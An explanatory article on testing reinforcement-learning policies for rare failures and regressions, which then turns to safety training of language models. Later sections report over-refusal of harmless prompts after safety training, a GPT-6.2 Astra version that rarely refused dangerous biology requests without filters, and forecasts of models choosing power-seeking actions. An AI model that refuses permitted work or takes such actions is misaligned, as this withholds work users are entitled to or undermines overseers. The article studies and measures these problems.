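Selecting test cases instead of drawing them at random makes failures a little easier to find. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares selection methods on well-trained policies that fail fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. One method reduced the effort needed to find the first failure by at least 40% compared with random testing. But 19 of the paper's experiments ended after 100,000 trials without a failure. Much larger reductions require some idea of where the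 failures are.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time from each of the riskiest 1% of starts, and never fails from the rest. Random testing would find about one failure per 10,000 episodes. An engineer who knew which starts were risky could test only those and find about one failure per 100 episodes.

These tests would exaggerate the failure rate a hundredfold, because the risky starts make up the whole test but only 1% of normal use. Counting each failure as 0.01 corrects for this. In 10,000 tests, the engineer would expect 100 failures, and 100 × 0.01 / 10,000 gives the right rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be about 10% of that rate, and random testing would need about a million episodes to be as precise. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. The weight on each result is the probability of the start in normal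 use divided by its probability in the test.

Nobody knows in advance which starting conditions are risky, and a good policy fails too rarely for a neural network to learn from its failures alone when it is likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which fail more often. The predictor takes the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration as inputs, and learns to estimate the probability of failure. These data come from the existing training run, so collecting them requires no extra episodes.

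The predictor can be useful even if it gets the size of the risk wrong. Suppose an early version of the policy fails a thousand times as often as the final one from every start. Predictions based on the early version would be a thousand times too high, but they would still rank the starts correctly.

The method draws a batch of starting states, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with new batches until the policy fails. Drawing a new batch each time limits the effect of a badly wrong prediction about any one state.

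To estimate the failure rate, the method draws a start x from the normal distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk. Otherwise it draws again. Each failure then counts as

Z / √f(x),

where Z is the average of √f over normal starts. In the example, √f is 0.1 for the risky starts and 0 for the others, so Z is 0.001 and each failure counts as 0.01, as before. If the predictions are exact, the square root gives the estimate with the lowest variance.

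Uesato and colleagues tested five policies on each of two tasks. In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, the starting condition is the position of the joints and a failure is a fall. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range over the five policies in brackets.

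| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

On Humanoid, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 76 minutes, 70 of which were spent training the predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five Humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to handle all of those starts.

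The reduction in episodes was smaller for estimating the failure rate, which requires finding all the important kinds of failure, not just one. On the driving task, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. On Humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000.

Better estimates also help engineers choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the Humanoid policy from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the predictor instead, they chose a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

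### When the safety objective creates a new kind of failure

The method assumes that the final policy fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions. A safety objective can break this assumption. For example, a car retrained to brake hard whenever the car ahead slows down may be hit from behind in traffic where earlier versions braked too gently to cause this. A predictor trained on those earlier versions would rate starting states in such traffic as harmless.

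Importance sampling doesn't fully solve this problem. In the earlier example, suppose the predictor assigns a failure risk of 1 in 100 to the risky starts and 1 in a million to all others. About half the tests then begin from the risky starts. Now suppose retraining creates a new group of starts, 0.01% of the total, from which the policy always fails. This doubles the failure rate to 2 in 10,000, but only about 1 test in 20,000 begins in the new group.

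In 1,000 tests, there is a 95% chance that none start in the new group, which leaves the estimate near 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, a single failure from that group usually raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. The method is unbiased because its estimates average out to the true rate, but an engineer who runs it once will probably get about half that rate. If the predictor rated the new group's risk as exactly zero, the method would never test that group, and even the average would be wrong.

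Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their Humanoid predictor also raises its estimate of failure risk for starts that differ greatly from those in its data. Engineers could also add episodes from the retraining run to the predictor's data, which would help if the new failures had already appeared during that run.

A more recent predictor, from *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses more of the training data. It is a *world model*, a network that predicts an episode step by step, including the policy's actions. To estimate the risk of a start, it generates several imagined episodes from that state. The table shows the average number of new failures found in 50 tests, using the best search method for each predictor.

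| Task | DreamTest | Best competing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found only 0.5 failures on the parking task. DreamTest's advantage over the best competitor was statistically significant on parking and driving but not on Humanoid. Its predictions were also the most accurate on average for unfamiliar starts, such as roads with sharper bends.

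Xu and colleagues also ran the final policies from starts in the training logs. On Humanoid, 439 of the 10,658 starts changed from failure to success and 406 changed from success to failure. The final policy failed from about 700 of the starts, so more than half of its failures came from starts where an earlier version had succeeded. On the driving task, changes from success to failure outnumbered changes from failure to success, 291 to 227.

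Some of these changes may be due to chance, since policies usually act partly at random during training. A training log is still an unreliable record of what the final policy can do. A predictor that learns only from logged outcomes treats those 406 Humanoid starts as evidence of safety.

### Searching for starts where only the new system fails

A failure predictor examines one policy at a time, so it can't distinguish a regression from a failure that was always there. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed a search that compares two systems directly. They used it to compare prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that reduced nuisance alerts, with its predecessor, TCAS.

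In ordinary adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the random events in a simulation and looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure. In the aircraft experiments, it chooses the simulator's random seed at each time step to control how the pilots fly when they aren't following an instruction from the system.

The differential version runs two simulators in parallel, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds. The total reward for a run is

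A_new − A_old + the sum of log probabilities of the events in both simulators.

For each system, A equals a positive constant R if the run ends in failure and −d otherwise, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The table shows the first two terms for R = 10,000 and distances in feet.

| New system | Old system | A_new − A_old |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by 600 | Misses by 600 | 0 |
| Misses by 200 | Misses by 900 | 700 |
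| Fails | Misses by 900 | 10,900 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |

A run scores higher when the new system comes closer to a collision than the old one, so the distances guide the search before it has found any failure. R has to be large compared with the distances, or the search could score well just by moving the aircraft far apart under the old system. The log probabilities favour realistic behaviour. Without them, the search could make a pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last moment, causing a collision that no system could prevent.

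The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible seed sequences. It concentrates on branches that have scored well but also tries some it has rarely visited. It doesn't need access to either system's internals, which was useful because the Federal Aviation Administration supplied both as compiled programs.

Lee and colleagues drew 2,700 starting states from a statistical model of US air traffic. They kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each state, 27,000 in total, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then swapped the roles of the two systems.

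| System tested | Baseline | Near mid-air collisions | Starting states that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X is safer than TCAS overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions in large sets of simulated encounters. Yet the search found ten starting states from which ACAS X could fail where TCAS did not. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards the altitude of another aircraft in level flight. TCAS instructed both pilots early enough to keep the aircraft apart, but ACAS X's instruction to the climbing aircraft to level off came too late.

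Alerting later reduces nuisance alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Lee and colleagues judged that all the encounters they found would be very rare in practice.

In a separate test of ACAS X alone, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions from 100 starting states, while tree search with the same computing time found several.

Because the algorithm selected for dangerous events, the counts of 28 and 39 are not failure rates. The search also can't find a fault that both systems share. It held each starting state fixed, although engineers could extend it by letting the first seed choose the starting state.

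Even with the same seed, the two systems can also face different events once they give different instructions. The search can therefore find sequences that are unlucky for the new system and lucky for the old one, so engineers should confirm a suspected regression with fresh runs of both.

### Using a harder start to prove that a failure was avoidable

When there is no old system to compare with, a crash may mean only that the start was infeasible. In software testing, an *oracle* is a rule that decides whether a test result reveals a fault. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) builds an oracle on the fact that a policy's failure was avoidable if the same policy is safe from a harder start.

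Formally, a start t is "easier" than a start s, or *relaxes* it, if every policy for s has a counterpart for t that succeeds under every sequence of random events in which the original succeeds from s. In Highway, a game that Eniser and colleagues wrote for their experiments, a policy drives a car through traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead relaxes the start, because the policy could make the same driving decisions and would have one fewer car to hit.

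The proof takes one line. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If t relaxes s, then P*(t) ≤ P*(s). So if π fails more often from t than from s,

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t).

Some policy therefore fails less often from t than π does. With deterministic dynamics, one safe run from s shows that t is feasible, so a failure from t is due to the policy.

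Because the oracle uses the policy as its own baseline, it is useful after retraining. Suppose a car retrained on fast approaches now stops safely when it closes at 20 m/s, but hits the car ahead at 10 m/s on the same road from the same distance. The slower approach is easier, so an engineer can conclude without the old policy that the crash was avoidable. To call it a regression, the engineer would still need to know that the old policy was safe in the slower case.

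Eniser and colleagues generate a varied pool of test states by taking random actions in the game. When the policy fails from one of these states, they create up to 500 slightly harder versions and look for one from which it succeeds. When the policy succeeds, they can create easier versions and look for failures. The changes have to be small because a policy that fails from one state is unlikely to succeed from a much harder one.

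They tested one policy in each of three games, averaging the results over eight 24-hour runs. In Highway, they could also calculate the exact set of avoidable failures. The oracle found 553.2 of the 588.7 test-pool states where a better policy would have failed less often. In a faster version of the test, which fixes the random events and runs the policy once from each state, it found 71.2 of 79.8 avoidable failures.

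The other games were LunarLander, where lowering the ground gives a spacecraft more time to land, and BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks over rough terrain and smoothing the ground makes walking easier. The fast version found 59.1 avoidable failures in LunarLander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker. At least half of the LunarLander failures in the test pool were unavoidable, so an engineer who treated every crash as a fault would waste a lot of time.

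The proof holds only if the change to the state meets the definition of a relaxation. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one doesn't affect the rest. On a real road, the driver behind the removed car might speed up into the gap and make the situation more dangerous. Smoother ground is probably easier for a walking robot, but Eniser and colleagues don't prove that it meets the definition.

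The oracle also misses mistakes that a policy makes consistently. The late-braking policy from the first section is an extreme case. On the slightly slippery road, it crashes at more than half of the feasible closing speeds. But making one of these starts harder, with a higher speed, a shorter gap or a more slippery road, never turns the crash into a success, so the oracle would report no faults.

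### Finding comparisons automatically

Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives the comparisons automatically for classical planning problems, such as moving packages between cities. These problems have deterministic actions and a complete symbolic description. The aim is to reach a target at the lowest cost, and failing to reach it counts as an infinite cost.

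Their method computes a number D(s, t), which is a guaranteed lower limit on how much cheaper the best plan from t is than the best plan from s. Suppose the policy reaches the target from s at a cost of 20, and D(s, t) = 5. The best plan from t can then cost at most 15. If the policy's plan from t costs 18, it is worse than necessary. In general, t reveals a fault if

policy's cost from s − policy's cost from t < D(s, t).

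D can also be negative. If it is −2, the best plan from t has a cost at most 2 higher than the best plan from s, so the policy is suboptimal from t if its cost there is more than 2 higher than its cost from s. The oracle can therefore use comparisons with slightly easier states as well as harder ones. It also detects policies that reach the target inefficiently, which a test that records only safety and failure would miss.

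Eisenhut and colleagues tried two ways to use these numbers. One changes a single feature of the test state and runs the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. The other keeps an upper limit on the lowest possible plan cost from each state and updates these limits whenever a policy run or a short search finds a lower-cost plan. The table shows the share of test states that each method proved to be faults in two of the nine planning domains.

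| Domain | Changing one feature | Shared cost limits | Shared limits with a 100-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.0% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.1% |

Combining the shared limits with a separate planning program gave the best overall results. But this automatic method doesn't yet apply to most robots and vehicles, because they have continuous states and no complete symbolic description.

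### Using earlier policies as oracles

Another policy's success can also prove that a failure was avoidable, as in relay evaluation. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) use versions of the policy saved during training. If any saved version does better from a state, the final policy has a fault there. They also switch between policies within a run, since one version may handle part of the task well without reaching the goal. In their planning experiments, this oracle matched the best existing ones, and combining it with them worked better than using it alone.

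This approach suits regression testing because each saved version can serve as a baseline. It could also catch some of the consistent mistakes that relaxations miss. For example, an earlier version of the late-braking car might have braked sooner, and its safe run would prove that the crash was avoidable.

Engineers can reuse the tests they find useful on later policies. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of policies to select tests that are solvable, varied and generally difficult. Rerunning such a suite takes little compute and helps engineers check that old faults haven't returned. However, training with a safety objective can create faults that none of the policies in the group had, so engineers also need to search each new version for new faults.

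### Certifying regions from samples

None of these searches can show that a policy is safe from starts they didn't test. The method in *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) can do this if it has a finite-state model of the environment. For each state, it calculates the probability of staying safe if the policy chose the best action in every untested state, and the probability if the policy chose the worst.

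If even the worst choices meet the safety requirement, the method certifies the state as safe without testing it. If even the best choices fail the requirement, the state is unsafe. The method ranks the remaining states by how much difference the next action could make, checks which action the policy takes in the highest-ranked ones, and repeats the calculation with those actions fixed.

This was tested on a small grid where a robot has to avoid lava surrounded by slippery tiles. With 49 cells and four directions to face, there are 196 states. For a policy always trained from the same starting state, checking its action only 33 times was enough to classify all of them, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. A second policy, trained from starts drawn uniformly from the whole grid, was safe from every state where safety was possible. This compares only two policies, but their training distributions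 would lead one to expect the difference.

Pranger and colleagues tested policies at five wind levels on a drone task with 25,517 states. At the two highest levels, there were 15 and 775 states from which the policies had less than the required 95% chance of safety, although another policy could have achieved it. Random testing also found hundreds of failures at these levels, but couldn't show which were avoidable.

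For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states, tested a fifth of each group and applied the result to the rest. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but an untested state in a group marked safe could still be unsafe. Even without this shortcut, the certificate applies only to the model, and the real machine may behave differently.

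The method in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) doesn't need a model of the environment, but it gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. It draws two boundaries around the states that appear safe, one cautious and one generous. Safety is most uncertain between the boundaries, so the method generates new training scenarios there and then redraws them both.

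They limit the probability of a violation with a formula based on N runs, k observed violations and m adjustable parameters in the boundary:

ε ≥ [k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))] / N.

δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 runs, 50 violations, 11 parameters and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7.9%, compared with an observed rate of 5%. The formula seems to lack a term, because it gives a bound of zero when there is one parameter and no violations, however few runs there are. The 3/n rule gives a sensible answer in that case.

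On the four-legged robot Ant, the extra training narrowed the bounds from 11–41% to 9–18%. These figures are still much too high for a system that must almost never fail. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that every starting state is safe, so their method can't reveal which starting states a policy no longer handles safely.

### Choosing a tool

The right tool depends on the question and on what the engineers have available.

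| Question | Tool | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this policy fail? | Failure predictor with importance sampling | A training log and some random tests |
| Where does the new policy fail but not the old one? | Differential stress testing | Both policies and control of the simulator's random seeds |
| Was this failure avoidable? | Relaxation oracle or saved policies | A way to make starts harder, or earlier versions of the policy |
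| Is the policy safe from every start in a region? | Model-based certification | An accurate model with a finite number of states |

Engineers who have retrained a policy for safety and still have the old one should begin with the differential search, since it looks directly for regressions. A failure predictor can add other dangerous starts to the list, and the oracles can help show which failures were avoidable. An oracle that finds no fault doesn't prove that a start is infeasible, so unexplained failures should stay on the list. Estimating the accident risk still requires random tests or correctly weighted ones.

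## Language models: prompts as starting states

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. It writes its response one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the starting state and each token as an action. The current state is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit, and separate networks then score the whole response. The training distribution is the mix of prompts used in training, and a failure is a harmful response.

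The dynamics are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Responses to the same prompt still vary, because the model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so each prompt has a probability of failure. The model's input contains the whole text but not what the user intends to do with the answer, so intent acts as a hidden parameter.

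### Harm averaged over prompts

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained two such networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

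Dai and colleagues start with the goal that every response to every prompt should satisfy a safety constraint. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average harmfulness score instead. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. From the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that still caused failures and added them to the training set, so some of the improvement may come from better starting states rather than the constraint.

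When the limit applies to the average cost, low costs from some prompts can offset high costs from others, as with the delivery robot in an earlier section. In Safe RLHF, even a limit of zero doesn't prevent this, because harmless responses have negative costs. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, whose responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit, although one of the two responses is harmful. If every response had one of these two costs, up to two-thirds could be harmful without the average exceeding zero.

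Peng and colleagues also began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were harmful. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer.

### Penalising each harmful response

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless response counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5.

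RePO trains the model to be helpful on every response and adds a penalty for the cost of harmful ones. The penalty's weight grows as violations accumulate, up to a cap, and never falls. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar but fixed penalty for driving, which applies to the expected cost from each state. RePO applies its penalty to each response, so a harmless response to the same prompt can't offset a harmful one.

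The table compares the two methods on two small models. The third column uses the cost model's judgement, and the last uses GPT-4's.

| Model and training | Average cost | Harmful (cost model) | Harmful (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
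| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. On Alpaca, the two methods had similar average costs, but RePO produced less than half as many responses classified as harmful using the cost model, as expected if Safe RLHF allowed compensation. However, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a model its developers had already released, so the two versions may differ in other ways. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions, but the average costs were far apart, and a stricter limit might have closed part of the gap.

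The cost model's figures probably make both methods look better than they are, because training used the same kind of cost model. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but the same method does better in both.

### Later constraints on harm

Not all later methods penalize each response separately. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also use a rectifier, but they apply it after averaging the costs. If two responses had costs of −10 and 5 and the limit were zero, the penalty would be max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the safe response would again offset the harmful one. Pandit and colleagues argue that a constraint on every response would make training brittle. Their cost model limits this offsetting because its scores run from 0 to 1. If harmful responses score close to 1 and the limit is 0.1, only about a tenth of responses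 can be harmful without exceeding the limit.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. When a response told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, the cost model marked it unsafe. Constraining every response can't correct such errors and would teach the language model to avoid similar harmless answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee, but it still concerns the average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still used a limit on expected harm as the standard formulation.

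*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of the model before safety training. The method sorts the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest, compares the two lists at each rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. One version counts only the most harmful responses. The cost model rated 97% of its responses safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but it was less helpful. On unfamiliar prompts, a separate judge found it less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference too small to be conclusive with three training seeds.

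The constraint adds up only the improvements, so a model could satisfy it while getting worse at other ranks. Chittepu and colleagues say that such losses typically shrink towards zero by the end of training. Because all the prompts are pooled, harmful responses could also move from one group of prompts to another without changing the distribution of costs.

### Why refusal changes the problem

Unlike a walking robot, which may start in a state from which every action leads to a fall, a language model can nearly always decline to answer. If only harm counts, almost every prompt is therefore feasible, and nobody needs to separate hard starts from impossible ones. But a bare refusal could itself do harm in some cases, such as in reply to someone in a crisis.

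If success only required a response to contain nothing harmful, a model that refused everything would have a safety rate of 100% and a coverage loss of zero. The measure therefore has to include usefulness. A response to a harmful prompt succeeds if it contains nothing harmful, but a response to a harmless prompt must also be useful.

When prompts are the starting states, the easy ones are the harmless prompts that the model reliably answered well before safety training. If safety training makes the model refuse some of them, the share it refuses is a coverage loss. Developers call such refusals *over-refusal*.

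### Measuring over-refusal

Models rarely refuse ordinary harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, so testing on them detects little over-refusal. Over-refusal benchmarks instead use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

XSTest has 250 such prompts, written by hand, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

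*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal. It also counts partial refusals separately and adds multi-turn conversations that test whether a model uses the context to recognise a harmless request.

The prompts in these benchmarks are deliberately confusing, so the scores don't measure how often a model refuses in normal use. Tests for harmful output similarly don't measure how often it occurs in normal use. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it built its main test from difficult conversations, so the error rates don't represent average traffic.

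As with robots, measuring what safety training changed requires a paired test, which in this case means running the same prompts before and after training. Developers should sample several responses to each prompt, because a model may refuse it on one attempt and answer it on the next.

### What happened in 2026 models

*System cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show that safety training can still cause this loss. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also made fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's comparisons are of overall rates, so Astra may still refuse some harmless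 prompts that Sol answered.

Developers also place filters around their models, and these can cause most of the loss on easy prompts. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It also reported some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely corrected with new standing instructions.

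Fable 5 also had separate classifiers that could block a request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Although Fable 5 had a low refusal rate on ordinary topics, another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

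*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic later cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests are still blocked. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also said the classifiers would still block some harmless uses because the model's greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin.

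A filter can also hide a regression in the model behind it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology test on which the model should refuse every request. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused with the outer filters off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. That version refused every request with the full safeguards on, so a test of the complete system would have missed the change. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

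### Safe answers instead of refusals

*OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can often give a useful response without the harmful part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that rewards such responses. The reward depends on the output, not on whether the prompt looks dangerous. A response that breaks the safety policy gets a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation. Any other response earns a reward for helpfulness, and a refusal can earn some of that reward by giving a reason and suggesting alternatives.

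Partial answers can help when the hidden parameter is the user's intent. The same chemistry question might come from a teacher or from someone planning an attack, and the model often can't tell which. If a partial answer is safe to give to either, the model can give it without guessing who is asking.

OpenAI used this training for GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found similar benefits in controlled experiments.

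Safe answers also make losses harder to count. If a teacher used to get a full explanation and now gets a polite summary, a refusal benchmark may show no change. To measure this loss, evaluators have to score how useful each answer is, just as engineers compare trip times for a car that stays safe but drives more slowly.

### Forecasting failures on rare prompts

Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while popular models receive billions a day. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At a billion prompts a day, a rate within that bound could mean up to three million failures daily.

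In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk by extrapolation. Their method keeps the ordinary distribution of prompts, unlike importance sampling. For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every sampled response is harmless, p may be 1 in 1,000 for one prompt and 1 in a billion for another.

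Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. For the riskiest prompts, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten highest values of p in the test, then use the formula for larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

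For example, suppose −ln Q(n) for model A is 16 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000. It halves with every tenfold increase in n, so it should be 4 at n = 10,000 and 2 at n = 100,000. For model B, it is 27 at n = 100 and falls to a third of its value with every tenfold increase. The table converts these figures into probabilities.

| n | Q(n), model A | Q(n), model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 530 billion |
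| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 13.5% | 36.8% |

Testing either model on 1,000 prompts, with one response to each, would almost certainly find no failures. B would look safer based on the values of p, but it is forecast to be more dangerous in use. Even A has a roughly 50% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

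Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. The alternative in the table fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled prompts, not just the riskiest. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

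| Forecast | Average error | Bell-curve alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the larger set of prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very wrong. Accuracy improved with larger samples, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative.

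Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but misses harmful responses that are worded differently. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses to each prompt, and the average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

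They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the alternative. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned action the more likely choice, the average errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the alternative.

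The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples, so the experiments don't establish how accurate a forecast for billions of prompts would be. The samples and the larger sets also came from the same distribution, but in practice, people who want harmful answers change their prompts when a model refuses, and new products attract new kinds of requests. Developers would also need to repeat the measurements after each round of safety training, since it can change both C and k.

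OpenAI has since made forecasting part of its safety testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Using real traffic makes the test prompts more like those the model will receive, although employees' requests may differ from the public's.
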